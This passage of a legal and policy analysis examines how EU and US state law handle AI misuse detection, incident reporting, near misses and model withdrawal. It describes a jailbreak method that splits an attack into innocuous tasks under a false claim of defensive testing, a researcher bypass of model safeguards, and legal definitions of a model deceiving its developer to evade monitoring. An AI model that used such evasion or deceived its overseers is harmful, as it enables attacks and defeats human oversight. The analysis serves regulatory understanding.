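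Gaps like this can greatly reduce a detection rate. Suppose a company detects 80% of the misuse in the traffic it keeps, but 30% of all misuse comes through customers whose data it does not keep. If it has no other way to detect that misuse, it catches only 56% of the total (0.8 × 0.7), and less if attackers move to those customers' services. A company that relies on log review should list this gap among its safeguards' limitations in its Model Report.

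Misuse is harder to trace when other firms build products on a developer's model. If a travel company runs a chatbot on the model, the developer may see thousands of people's requests under a single account. It may not be able to tell whether forty suspicious questions came from one person or forty, and banning the account would cut off all the travel company's customers. Measure 3.5 explicitly extends monitoring to a signatory's own products, but not to those of other firms. A provider that has published a model's weights cannot see what people do with their own copies.

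The Code relies mainly on cooperation to fill these gaps. Its fifth recital mentions agreements to share information with firms that build on the model, and Measure 9.1 requires signatories to tell those firms about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. A developer could ask for more in its contracts, for instance by requiring the travel company to attach a coded user identifier to every request. The developer could then trace a series of questions to one person and block that person without learning their name.

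EU data-protection law also limits what a company can record about the users it does see. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, confirms that privacy and data-protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act. A company that reads users' conversations to meet its monitoring duties under the Code therefore still needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

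Under strict conditions, the Omnibus lets companies process especially sensitive personal data, such as health information, to detect and correct bias. It contains no similar permission for detecting misuse, even though an investigator who opens a flagged conversation about poisons may find the user's medical history in it.

Lawmakers evidently thought companies could track misuse lawfully. Recital 12 of the Omnibus, which discusses the ban on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material, suggests that providers with control over a system could follow and report cases of misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". It does not explain how. A company could scan conversations automatically, let staff open only the flagged ones and delete the rest after 30 days, but it would still have to show that each step was lawful.

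Deleting logs quickly makes slow misuse harder to find. If a company deletes logs after 30 days and someone spreads a weapons project over six months without triggering an alert, an investigator who opens the account at the end will see only the last 30 days. The company could keep a risk score for each account longer than the conversations, which would preserve some of the pattern while storing less about the person. The score would still be personal data, so the company would also have to justify how long it kept the score.

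## Deciding whether misuse must be reported, and when

A developer that monitors its model closely will probably find misuse every day, and most cases will end with a warning or a ban. The developer has to tell a regulator about a case only if it meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. The EU definition can cover harm to a single person, while the definitions in California, New York and Illinois exclude almost everything an abuse team handles.

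### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, which Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists as:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
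- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

There is no minimum number of victims, so one death can be enough. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to empty one pensioner's savings account may also have caused serious harm to property, although the Act sets no minimum loss.

The word "indirectly" is important for misuse because a person usually has to act on the model's answer before any harm occurs. If a user gets help writing malware and then releases it on a hospital's network, the model has contributed only indirectly, but the definition still covers the incident. The harm must have happened, so there is no serious incident if the user loses his account before using the malware.

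Article 55(1)(c) applies this definition to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the text). The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days, so a provider outside the Code of Practice must judge what counts as undue delay.

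Providers of high-risk AI systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73, with deadlines of two, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm. Like the monitoring duty in Article 72, it has little practical effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* describes draft guidance on Article 73 that clarifies definitions and gives examples, and invites comments until 7 November 2025. The draft expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025), but both duties depend on the same definition, so a model provider can still use the guidance to work out what that definition covers.

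### What signatories have to report

Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, turns Article 55(1)(c) into a series of reports. The first has to cover:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- which model was involved;
- what material is available to show the model's involvement;
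- what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The signatory can later add a root cause analysis and any pattern in its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident. The analysis describes the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented.

For a company that relies on detection and bans, the root cause analysis is the most revealing part of the report. Suppose its classifier flagged an account, the user launched an attack on the seventh day, and nobody opened the case until nine days after the flag. The analysis should include that nine-day delay, so that the AI Office can compare it with the response time the company claimed when it justified release.

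A company can only write this analysis if it still has the evidence. According to the chapter's tenth recital, relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a signatory learns of an incident, so signatories should keep records before incidents occur. A company that has already deleted the conversations may say so in its report, but the deletion would count against any claim that its monitoring is adequate. Signatories must keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years.

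While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Banning the person responsible would rarely be enough to resolve an incident. If they used a jailbreak that still works for everyone else, the incident is probably unresolved and the updates continue until the signatory has a fix.

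The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). According to both the Code and the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* discusses the Commission's position).

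### Critical safety incidents under the state laws

The state laws use a different term and a much narrower test. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which is part of the amended RAISE Act, covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
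- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, describes the two states' definitions as identical. Her paraphrase of the California law adds loss of property to the third item, but Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of that law and the New York text both mention only death and bodily injury. The Illinois definition, which Morrison Foerster sets out in full, has the same four items.

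If misuse by a customer qualifies at all, it will nearly always be under the second item. The first requires someone to tamper with or steal the weights. The third requires the model to be out of control, but in most misuse the model does what the user wants. The fourth requires the model to deceive its developer, so it does not cover a user who deceives the model, for instance by claiming to be a safety researcher.

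The second item depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It is unclear whether the actual harm has to reach that threshold. If someone releases a nerve agent in a crowded station and it kills three people when it could have killed hundreds, a lawyer could argue that the risk materialised but did less damage than feared. The more natural reading is that a risk of mass death materialises only once many people have died or suffered serious injury, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that reading to avoid reporting three deaths.

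The New York amendment excludes loss of equity value from property damage, so a fall in share price does not count toward the $1 billion threshold. A company that loses $2 billion in market value after an AI-assisted hack may have suffered only $10 million of damage that counts.

State reports are also much shorter than EU ones. Developers must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description. California's and New York's reporting mechanisms also cover whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of the model. None of the three laws requires a root cause analysis, so a developer could report an incident without explaining which safeguard failed.

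### The deadlines and what starts them

The reporting deadline was one of the main points in the negotiations over New York's RAISE Act. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul proposed California's rule, which allowed 15 days and applied only when an incident had definitely taken place, but legislative leaders secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report on reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Illinois later adopted the 72-hour deadline.

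| Regime | Event | First report due | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
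| AI Act, for providers outside the Code | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Not specified |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
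| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk |

California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority for the incident, such as the police.

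The 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses the imminent risk. Suppose a company finds that a user has obtained instructions for a poison and plans to use it tomorrow. The rule does not require the company to warn the police, because no critical safety incident has happened yet. The company may have duties under other laws, and it would have good reason to call the police anyway.

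The Code's deadlines apply even if a signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, and it may depart from them only in exceptional circumstances. Weekends probably count, because the Code gives these deadlines in days but gives the permitted delay for a Model Report in business days.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72-hour reporting period as soon as the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief, even if its lawyers haven't reached a conclusion. A court would probably treat a night-shift investigator's knowledge as the company's. Staff who review flagged accounts therefore need a rule for when to wake someone up and a record of when they first saw the evidence.

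California's reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, which benefits a company that bans an account without investigating what the user did next. Signatories of the Code have less freedom to do this because they must review outside sources, such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents.

A federal reporting system could eventually replace the state reports. All three laws let state officials designate equivalent federal requirements, which developers can then follow instead. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois will accept only a federal system that also includes independent audits.

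### The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches

The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches is hard to reconcile with the AI Act. Measure 9.3 requires a first report within five days if a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. But a breach is not one of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition of any term defined in Article 3 "shall prevail" over competing interpretations.

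On a strict reading, a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four harms. The five-day rule still matters, because it shortens the deadline for some incidents. If hackers use a model to break into a company and destroy valuable data, the signatory would normally have 15 days to report the serious harm to property, but the breach reduces this to five. If they only look around the network and leave, the signatory has nothing to report.

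On a broad reading, the breach must be reported even if it leads to no further harm. Measure 9.3 lists breaches alongside deaths and infrastructure failures as outcomes that require a report, without mentioning any further harm. The ninth recital also calls for the Code to be read in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which includes cyber offence. It would be odd if a signatory could wait to report the theft of its most dangerous model until someone used the stolen copy to hurt people.

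The strict reading is legally stronger. The Code's purpose can help settle an ambiguous phrase, but the glossary directly addresses conflicts over defined terms, and "serious incident" is a defined term. The rest of Measure 9.3 also follows the Act closely. Its deadlines of two, ten and 15 days match those in Article 73, and only the five-day category has no counterpart there.

The difference may be small in practice because many breaches expose personal data. EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right, so a breach may involve an infringement of the kind the Act lists. Not every breach does, because a company can suffer a data breach despite having taken every security measure the law required, and a break-in at a company outside the EU may not involve obligations under EU law.

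A signatory that finds a serious breach should report it within five days, whichever reading is correct. Reporting takes little effort and admits no wrongdoing, whereas a signatory that stays silent is relying on the AI Office to prefer the strict reading. Only the strict reading is open to a provider outside the Code, because Measure 9.3 does not apply to that provider. The Commission could settle which reading is correct with a sentence of guidance.

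### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its tool that lets a model do programming work. The company described the case on 13 November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

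The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. To get past Claude's refusals, the attackers split their work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

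Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Its reactive safeguards stopped the campaign and limited the damage, but the attackers had already broken into several networks.

At the time, California's law had not taken effect, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the EU duties. If the same events happened today, the answer under the Code would depend on how the AI Office read the five-day rule. On the broad reading, the successful intrusions would clearly be serious cybersecurity breaches. Suppose Anthropic confirmed on day 3 of its investigation that Claude had helped the attackers into one company's network. Its first report would be due by day 8, before the investigation had finished. If Anthropic took until day 45 to strengthen its safeguards against the method, it would have to submit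 an update by day 36 and a final report by day 105.

On the strict reading, Anthropic would have to check whether the campaign caused one of the four harms. Its account mentions no deaths and no disruption of critical infrastructure. Stolen documents might count as serious harm to property, and stolen personal data might involve an infringement of data-protection law if the victims were subject to EU rules. If neither applied, the campaign would not be a serious incident, and Anthropic would not have to report the intrusions.

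The campaign would not be reportable under any of the three state laws, even if Claude met their definition of a frontier model:

- nobody stole or altered Claude's weights;
- nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion, and human decisions during the attacks make it doubtful that Claude acted without meaningful oversight;
- the attackers kept control of the model, and Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries;
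- the attackers deceived Claude, but Claude did not deceive Anthropic to get around its monitoring.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would probably have led to a different answer. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, its definition of a safety incident included unauthorised use of a frontier model and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if either provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. A state-sponsored group getting an AI model to do most of the work of breaking into government agencies is quite strong evidence of such a risk.

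### Why most misuse stays below the state thresholds

If GTG-1002 falls outside the state laws, nearly all other detected misuse will too. A series of separate frauds would not count as a single incident, even if total losses across thousands of victims exceeded $1 billion.

Successful detection makes a case less likely to meet the reporting threshold. If an abuse team stops someone halfway through a biological weapons project, it prevents the deaths that would have made the case reportable. Unless the developer reports it voluntarily, the state may therefore never learn about the misuse that gives the best evidence of how dangerous the model is.

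These hypothetical cases show how the regimes differ:

| Event | EU Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets part of a method for making a nerve agent, and the company bans him before he hurts anyone | No separate report, but a near miss | No report |
| A fraudster uses a model to take one person's life savings | Report within 15 days if the loss counts as serious harm to property | No report |
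| Criminals direct a model through a cyberattack on a hospital, and a patient dies as a result | Report within 5 days, or 2 if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | No report |
| A thief copies a model's weights, but no further harm follows | Report within 5 days on the broad reading only | No report |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which materially raises catastrophic risk | No report unless one of the Code's listed outcomes follows | Report |
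| A user makes a chemical weapon with expert-level help from a model and kills 60 people | Report within 10 days | Report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states |

The states ask for more than the EU only in the fifth case. They require a report of deception by a model before it has hurt anyone, but have no similar rule for a user who defeats the safeguards.

### Near misses

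The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise." Signatories do not have to report near misses individually, but they must include data on them in a serious incident report if they form a pattern that can reasonably be connected with the incident. For example, after a successful attack on a water company, a signatory might have to disclose that it had banned six other accounts for trying the same method.

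A signatory may also have to update its Model Report if a near miss undermines the case for release, and the AI Office may then learn about the blocked misuse from the update.

Near misses involving another company's model can also count, if that model has materially similar capabilities, tendencies and affordances. When a developer publishes how attackers got around its safeguards, signatories with similar models should check whether the same method would work on theirs. If it would, and their case for release assumed it wouldn't, they may have to revise that case even if nobody has attacked their models.

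Only some blocked requests are near misses. A student who asks how to make sarin and gets a refusal was never close to causing a serious incident, but a user who spent three weeks extracting a working method and lost his account the day before buying the ingredients came much closer. The Code has no test for what counts as a near miss, so a signatory has to set its own and apply it consistently.

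Why an incident did not happen is often as informative as how close it came to happening. If a company expected to catch attackers within 48 hours and did so, the case supports its justification for release. If it caught someone only because he used the same credit card as a previously banned customer, its safeguards nearly failed, and it cannot expect the next attacker to make the same mistake. A signatory that records only the number of bans would lose this information.

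### California's reporting portal

Of the three states, only California has a reporting duty already in force. The state has opened the reporting channel that its law requires. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to the confidential portal but does not give the number of reports the office has received.

According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so it is hard for outsiders to learn what has been reported. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. When they do, they must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

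The first official summary of incidents should come in 2027. From 1 January that year, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

A low incident count in California's first report would be weak evidence that developers' safeguards are working. State officials decided that even the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold. A count of zero could mean that no misuse came close to catastrophe, that companies caught every serious attempt before anyone died, or that they failed to notice something they should have reported.

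### Whether developers should report more

Incident reporting is meant to track severe or high-risk events and address them in time, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. New York's legislature went further. In its findings, which the New York State Senate prints with the amendment, it wanted authorities to know about "ongoing and emerging risks" and to be able to monitor dangerous capabilities as they appear. A definition that mostly requires death or injury before an incident is reportable serves New York's aim poorly, because by then the risk has already emerged.

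Wider reporting would also let a regulator see patterns that no single company can. An attacker banned by one developer can open an account with another, and each developer may see only a few odd requests. If both had to report serious attempts to obtain weapons, the regulator could connect the reports. It could also compare how far attackers got at different companies before being stopped, which would be far better evidence of how well companies detect misuse than their own descriptions.

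Aviation offers a precedent. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The comparison is imperfect because pilots mostly report mistakes, while attackers study any published account of how they might be caught. But a regulator can keep individual reports confidential and publish only totals, as the state laws already require for critical safety incidents.

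One practical objection to mandatory reporting is the number of reports. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may ban thousands of accounts a week, and a small state office could not read a file on each. Most would describe petty fraud or teenagers testing the model's limits. Reports about individual users also raise privacy problems, particularly when the company has mistaken a novelist or a chemistry teacher for a threat. Gluck notes a related concern that California's and New York's public reporting channels may bring in unverified claims.

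A duty to report detected misuse could also discourage companies from looking for it. A developer that reviews all its traffic would have much more to report than one that reviews a tenth of it, and could look more dangerous. New York's reasonable-belief standard limits one form of this problem, because a company cannot delay the start of the reporting period by refusing to reach a conclusion, but it does not address companies that never collect the facts.

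These objections are strong against reporting every ban, but much weaker against reporting a small class of serious cases. Lawmakers could require a report whenever a user defeats the safeguards and gets substantial help towards a weapon or a major cyberattack, even if no one is harmed. Developers could also report quarterly totals of near misses and the share of traffic they reviewed, so that officials would not mistake thorough monitoring for an unsafe model. Such a rule would have required a report on GTG-1002 in all three states, and probably on few other cases that year.

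## Patching, restricting or withdrawing a model

After a developer stops one person from misusing its model, it still has to decide whether the model can stay on the market as it is. A patch is often enough. Under the EU rules, the developer is expected to do more if the misuse shows that it was wrong to consider the risk acceptable, and the Commission can then require it to restrict or withdraw the model. American state laws leave that decision almost entirely to the developer.

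### When an incident counts as resolved

Under the Code's glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, an incident is resolved only if the signatory has adopted measures to deal with the related systemic risks and, if possible, the harm.

Suppose a user jailbreaks a model, writes malware with it and uses the malware to lock a clinic's patient records. Banning the user keeps them off that account but doesn't help the clinic. To repair the harm, the AI company could give the clinic's engineers the conversations that show how the malware works. It would then search its logs for other people who used the jailbreak, test what else the jailbreak unlocks, and patch the model against it.

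Banning the user may be enough if the case fits what the provider already expected. A provider that lets its model answer some ambiguous security questions knows that a few users will abuse the answers, and may have counted that harm in its acceptance determination. If it finds that such cases are still within its estimate, it has assessed the risk and can argue that its existing safeguards mitigate it.

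The definition of a resolved incident requires the signatory to have "adopted" the measures, but doesn't require proof that they work. A signatory could therefore call an incident resolved on the day it deploys a patch. It would do better to have skilled testers attack the patch during the 60 days before its final report is due. If they bypass it easily, the signatory should treat the incident as unresolved and keep sending the AI Office updates.

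### Which changes need a new assessment first

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory can also have grounds to update its Model Report because of a serious incident or new evidence that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate. To make the update, the signatory has to repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate.

The company normally has a reasonable time to do this, but when its own deliberate change to the model triggers the update, it must complete both the assessment and the new report before it releases the change. Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, so a patch that fell under this rule could take a month to reach users.

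The rule should rarely delay an urgent patch, because it applies only when the change itself gives grounds to doubt the justification. A filter that blocks a newly discovered jailbreak strengthens the case for release. The jailbreak itself may have undermined that case, which would trigger the update, but the company can still deploy the patch the same day and assess the wider risk afterwards.

It is a little less clear whether a patch made by retraining needs a full assessment first. Developers often patch a model by training it to refuse more, and the Code gives further post-training as an example of how a model's capabilities or tendencies can change. That example covers only material changes, though, and teaching a model to refuse one trick would seldom be one. Delaying a good patch by a month would also defeat the Code's aim of mitigating systemic risk. A cautious lawyer might still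 want the full assessment first.

Retraining can have side effects, however, such as making a model easier to fool in another way. A company should at least rerun the jailbreaks it knows about before deploying the new version.

| Change | Likely effect on the case for release | When to complete the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a filter against a known jailbreak | Strengthens it | After the patch, if the jailbreak itself undermined the case |
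| Retraining the model to refuse that jailbreak | Strengthens it, unless tests find side effects | Same |
| Loosening a filter that blocks too many harmless requests | May weaken it | Before release, if the justification no longer holds |
| Giving the model a tool for scanning networks | May weaken it | Same |
| Combining a patch and a new tool in one release | Could go either way | Before release, if the tool undermines the justification |

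The last row gives a practical reason to release urgent patches separately from product upgrades. A company that combines them may have to hold back the patch while it assesses the upgrade.

After approving an updated report, the company has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. The extension of up to 15 business days for new models also applies to updates, on the same conditions. As worded, the extension delays only the delivery of the report, so a company cannot use it to release a weakening change before assessing the risk.

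### When a patch is not enough

Measure 4.2, which governs the decision to release a model, continues to apply after release because the signatory is still making the model available. If a risk becomes unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that it soon will, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

The words "as necessary" let the company choose the mildest step that makes the risk acceptable. It might switch off one tool, stop accepting new customers or limit some functions to users whose identity it has verified. In EU product law, withdrawal generally means stopping further supply, and recall means taking back products customers already have. A company that runs the model on its own servers does both when it shuts off all access.

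The invented example of a model that can break into servers shows when a company would have to do this. The company accepts at most 800 compromised servers. Its bans limit the users it detects to 320 servers, but the users it misses break into another 40 a day until it patches the jailbreak. Suppose the engineers report on day 2 that the patch will take five weeks instead of seven days. The total would pass 800 after day 12 and reach 1,720 by day 35. Because the company can foresee this on day 2, it should restrict the model then, perhaps by blocking all requests to probe other people's servers.

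A failure of this kind may also show that the company's framework is inadequate. The framework governs decisions about all of the company's models, while a Model Report usually covers one. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or their compliance with it, has become materially weaker. The Code gives the example of safeguards becoming materially less effective, as when a single jailbreak defeats a classifier that protects three models.

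The company must check whether the framework will still suit its models over the next 12 months. It must also list each time it failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, and explain why. If those failures could recur, it needs a plan to correct them. For example, a company that promised to review flagged accounts within 24 hours but takes five days could hire more reviewers.

### What the Commission can demand

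If a company handles all this badly, the AI Office will probably contact it informally first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as the Office's "first tool of choice". If those talks are not sufficient, the Office may use its formal powers.

#### Information and evaluations

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If a company relies on detection and patching, the Commission could ask for the dates of alerts, bans and patches, and for the results of tests with planted accounts. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains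 responsible for what they say.

If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, allows the European Commission to request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while using it, and its access can include every level that the provider's own employees have.

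The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that would record the evaluators' activity. This stops the company from learning what they are testing, but it could also turn off the monitoring that a case for reactive safeguards depends on. To find out whether the company's investigators catch attackers, the AI Office would have to leave logging on and use accounts the company couldn't recognise. Article 92 covers evaluations of the model, so it is unclear how far it extends to testing the staff who review accounts. Requesting their records under Article 91 would be legally safer.

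#### Mitigation, restriction and withdrawal

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures from a model's provider where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover general duties such as documentation. It can ask for mitigation if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

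The list of duties that the Commission can tell a provider to comply with leaves out Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The Commission therefore probably has to evaluate a model before it can demand a new filter or faster patches. Oddly, the power to demand withdrawal has no such condition. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted the harsher measure to be easier to impose, and EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate. Outside an emergency, the Commission would therefore struggle to defend demanding the withdrawal of a model it had not examined.

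A provider can avoid a demand by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a company could commit to patching severe jailbreaks within eight days and having outsiders test its detection every month. Making these voluntary targets binding would make them enforceable, so the company has a strong reason to propose figures it has already achieved in tests.

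#### Fines and urgent measures

A provider cannot safely ignore a measure requested under Article 93, even though the article uses the word "request". *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider for failing to comply with a requested measure, withholding information or access, or infringing the Act's relevant provisions, which would include Article 55.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. A new jailbreak that nobody could reasonably have anticipated would not by itself justify a fine, but leaving a known jailbreak unpatched for months might. In setting the amount, the Commission considers how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under the Code.

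Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from when it ended. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The Commission can reopen a case it closed without a fine if the provider breaks binding commitments, if the Commission relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

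The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence available before a full investigation points to one.

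After a serious jailbreak, the Commission would therefore have to identify an apparent breach as well as a danger, such as a failure to mitigate the risk adequately under Article 55. Companies get at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before a fine, but the regulation sets no equivalent period for interim measures. A company whose case depends on patching could therefore lose access to the EU market before its patch was ready.

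A provider might challenge this power in court. The Act's articles on requests, evaluations and fines do not mention interim measures. Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings on fines. A provider could argue that an order to stop supplying a model goes beyond such arrangements, and the Commission could answer that the Act already lets it request withdrawal. A company preparing for release should assume that the power is valid.

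### Correcting high-risk systems

The Act sets a stricter duty on providers of high-risk AI systems and a firmer deadline for the regulator. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. A provider whose recruitment tool fails the Act's security requirements cannot leave it as it is merely because few applicants have exploited the weakness. The duty does not begin until December 2027 for the first group of high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 20*.

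National authorities enforce the rules on systems under Article 79, which takes effect on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. In the pre-Omnibus wording, set out in European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority evaluates any AI system it has sufficient reason to consider a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

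Article 93 has no comparable deadline for general-purpose models. Until the high-risk rules apply, Article 79 is most likely to matter for prohibited systems, such as an image generator without reasonable safeguards against non-consensual intimate images. A national measure against a prohibited system is treated as justified across the EU unless another authority or the Commission objects within 30 days, or within three months for other breaches.

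### Whether American states can order a fix

None of the three state laws lets an official order a developer to patch, restrict or withdraw a model. The laws rely on civil penalties instead. Even New York's new office has no power like the one in Article 93. The Newsom administration has recommended an emergency shutdown power, which suggests that California officials do not already have one.

An Attorney General who wanted to change how a model operates would need a court order, most likely under a general business law. California's Unfair Competition Law lets judges stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. New York's Attorney General can seek an order against repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, and Illinois has a similar procedure for deceptive and unfair practices.

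These laws would work best against broken promises. If a developer has committed in its framework to suspending a model whenever a severe jailbreak remains unpatched for ten days, a judge could order the developer to keep that commitment or stop advertising it. Without such a promise, the Attorney General would have to show that continuing to supply the model was itself unlawful or unfair. The frontier AI laws would help only a little with this, because they set no limit on risk.

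### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government has stronger powers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with live filters against dangerous cyber requests. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

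A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The law firm called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind. No state was involved, and the government did not have to find that Anthropic had broken a safety rule.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is an interested party, and it says the government's letter did not detail the government's concern, so the government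 may have seen a danger that Anthropic's account leaves out.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) defended the company's reliance on several layers of safeguards. It argued that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks. Anthropic's strategy was to make them narrow or hard to find, and to monitor use so that it could quickly detect and stop successful attacks. The company had also begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. It said that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially halt new releases of frontier models.

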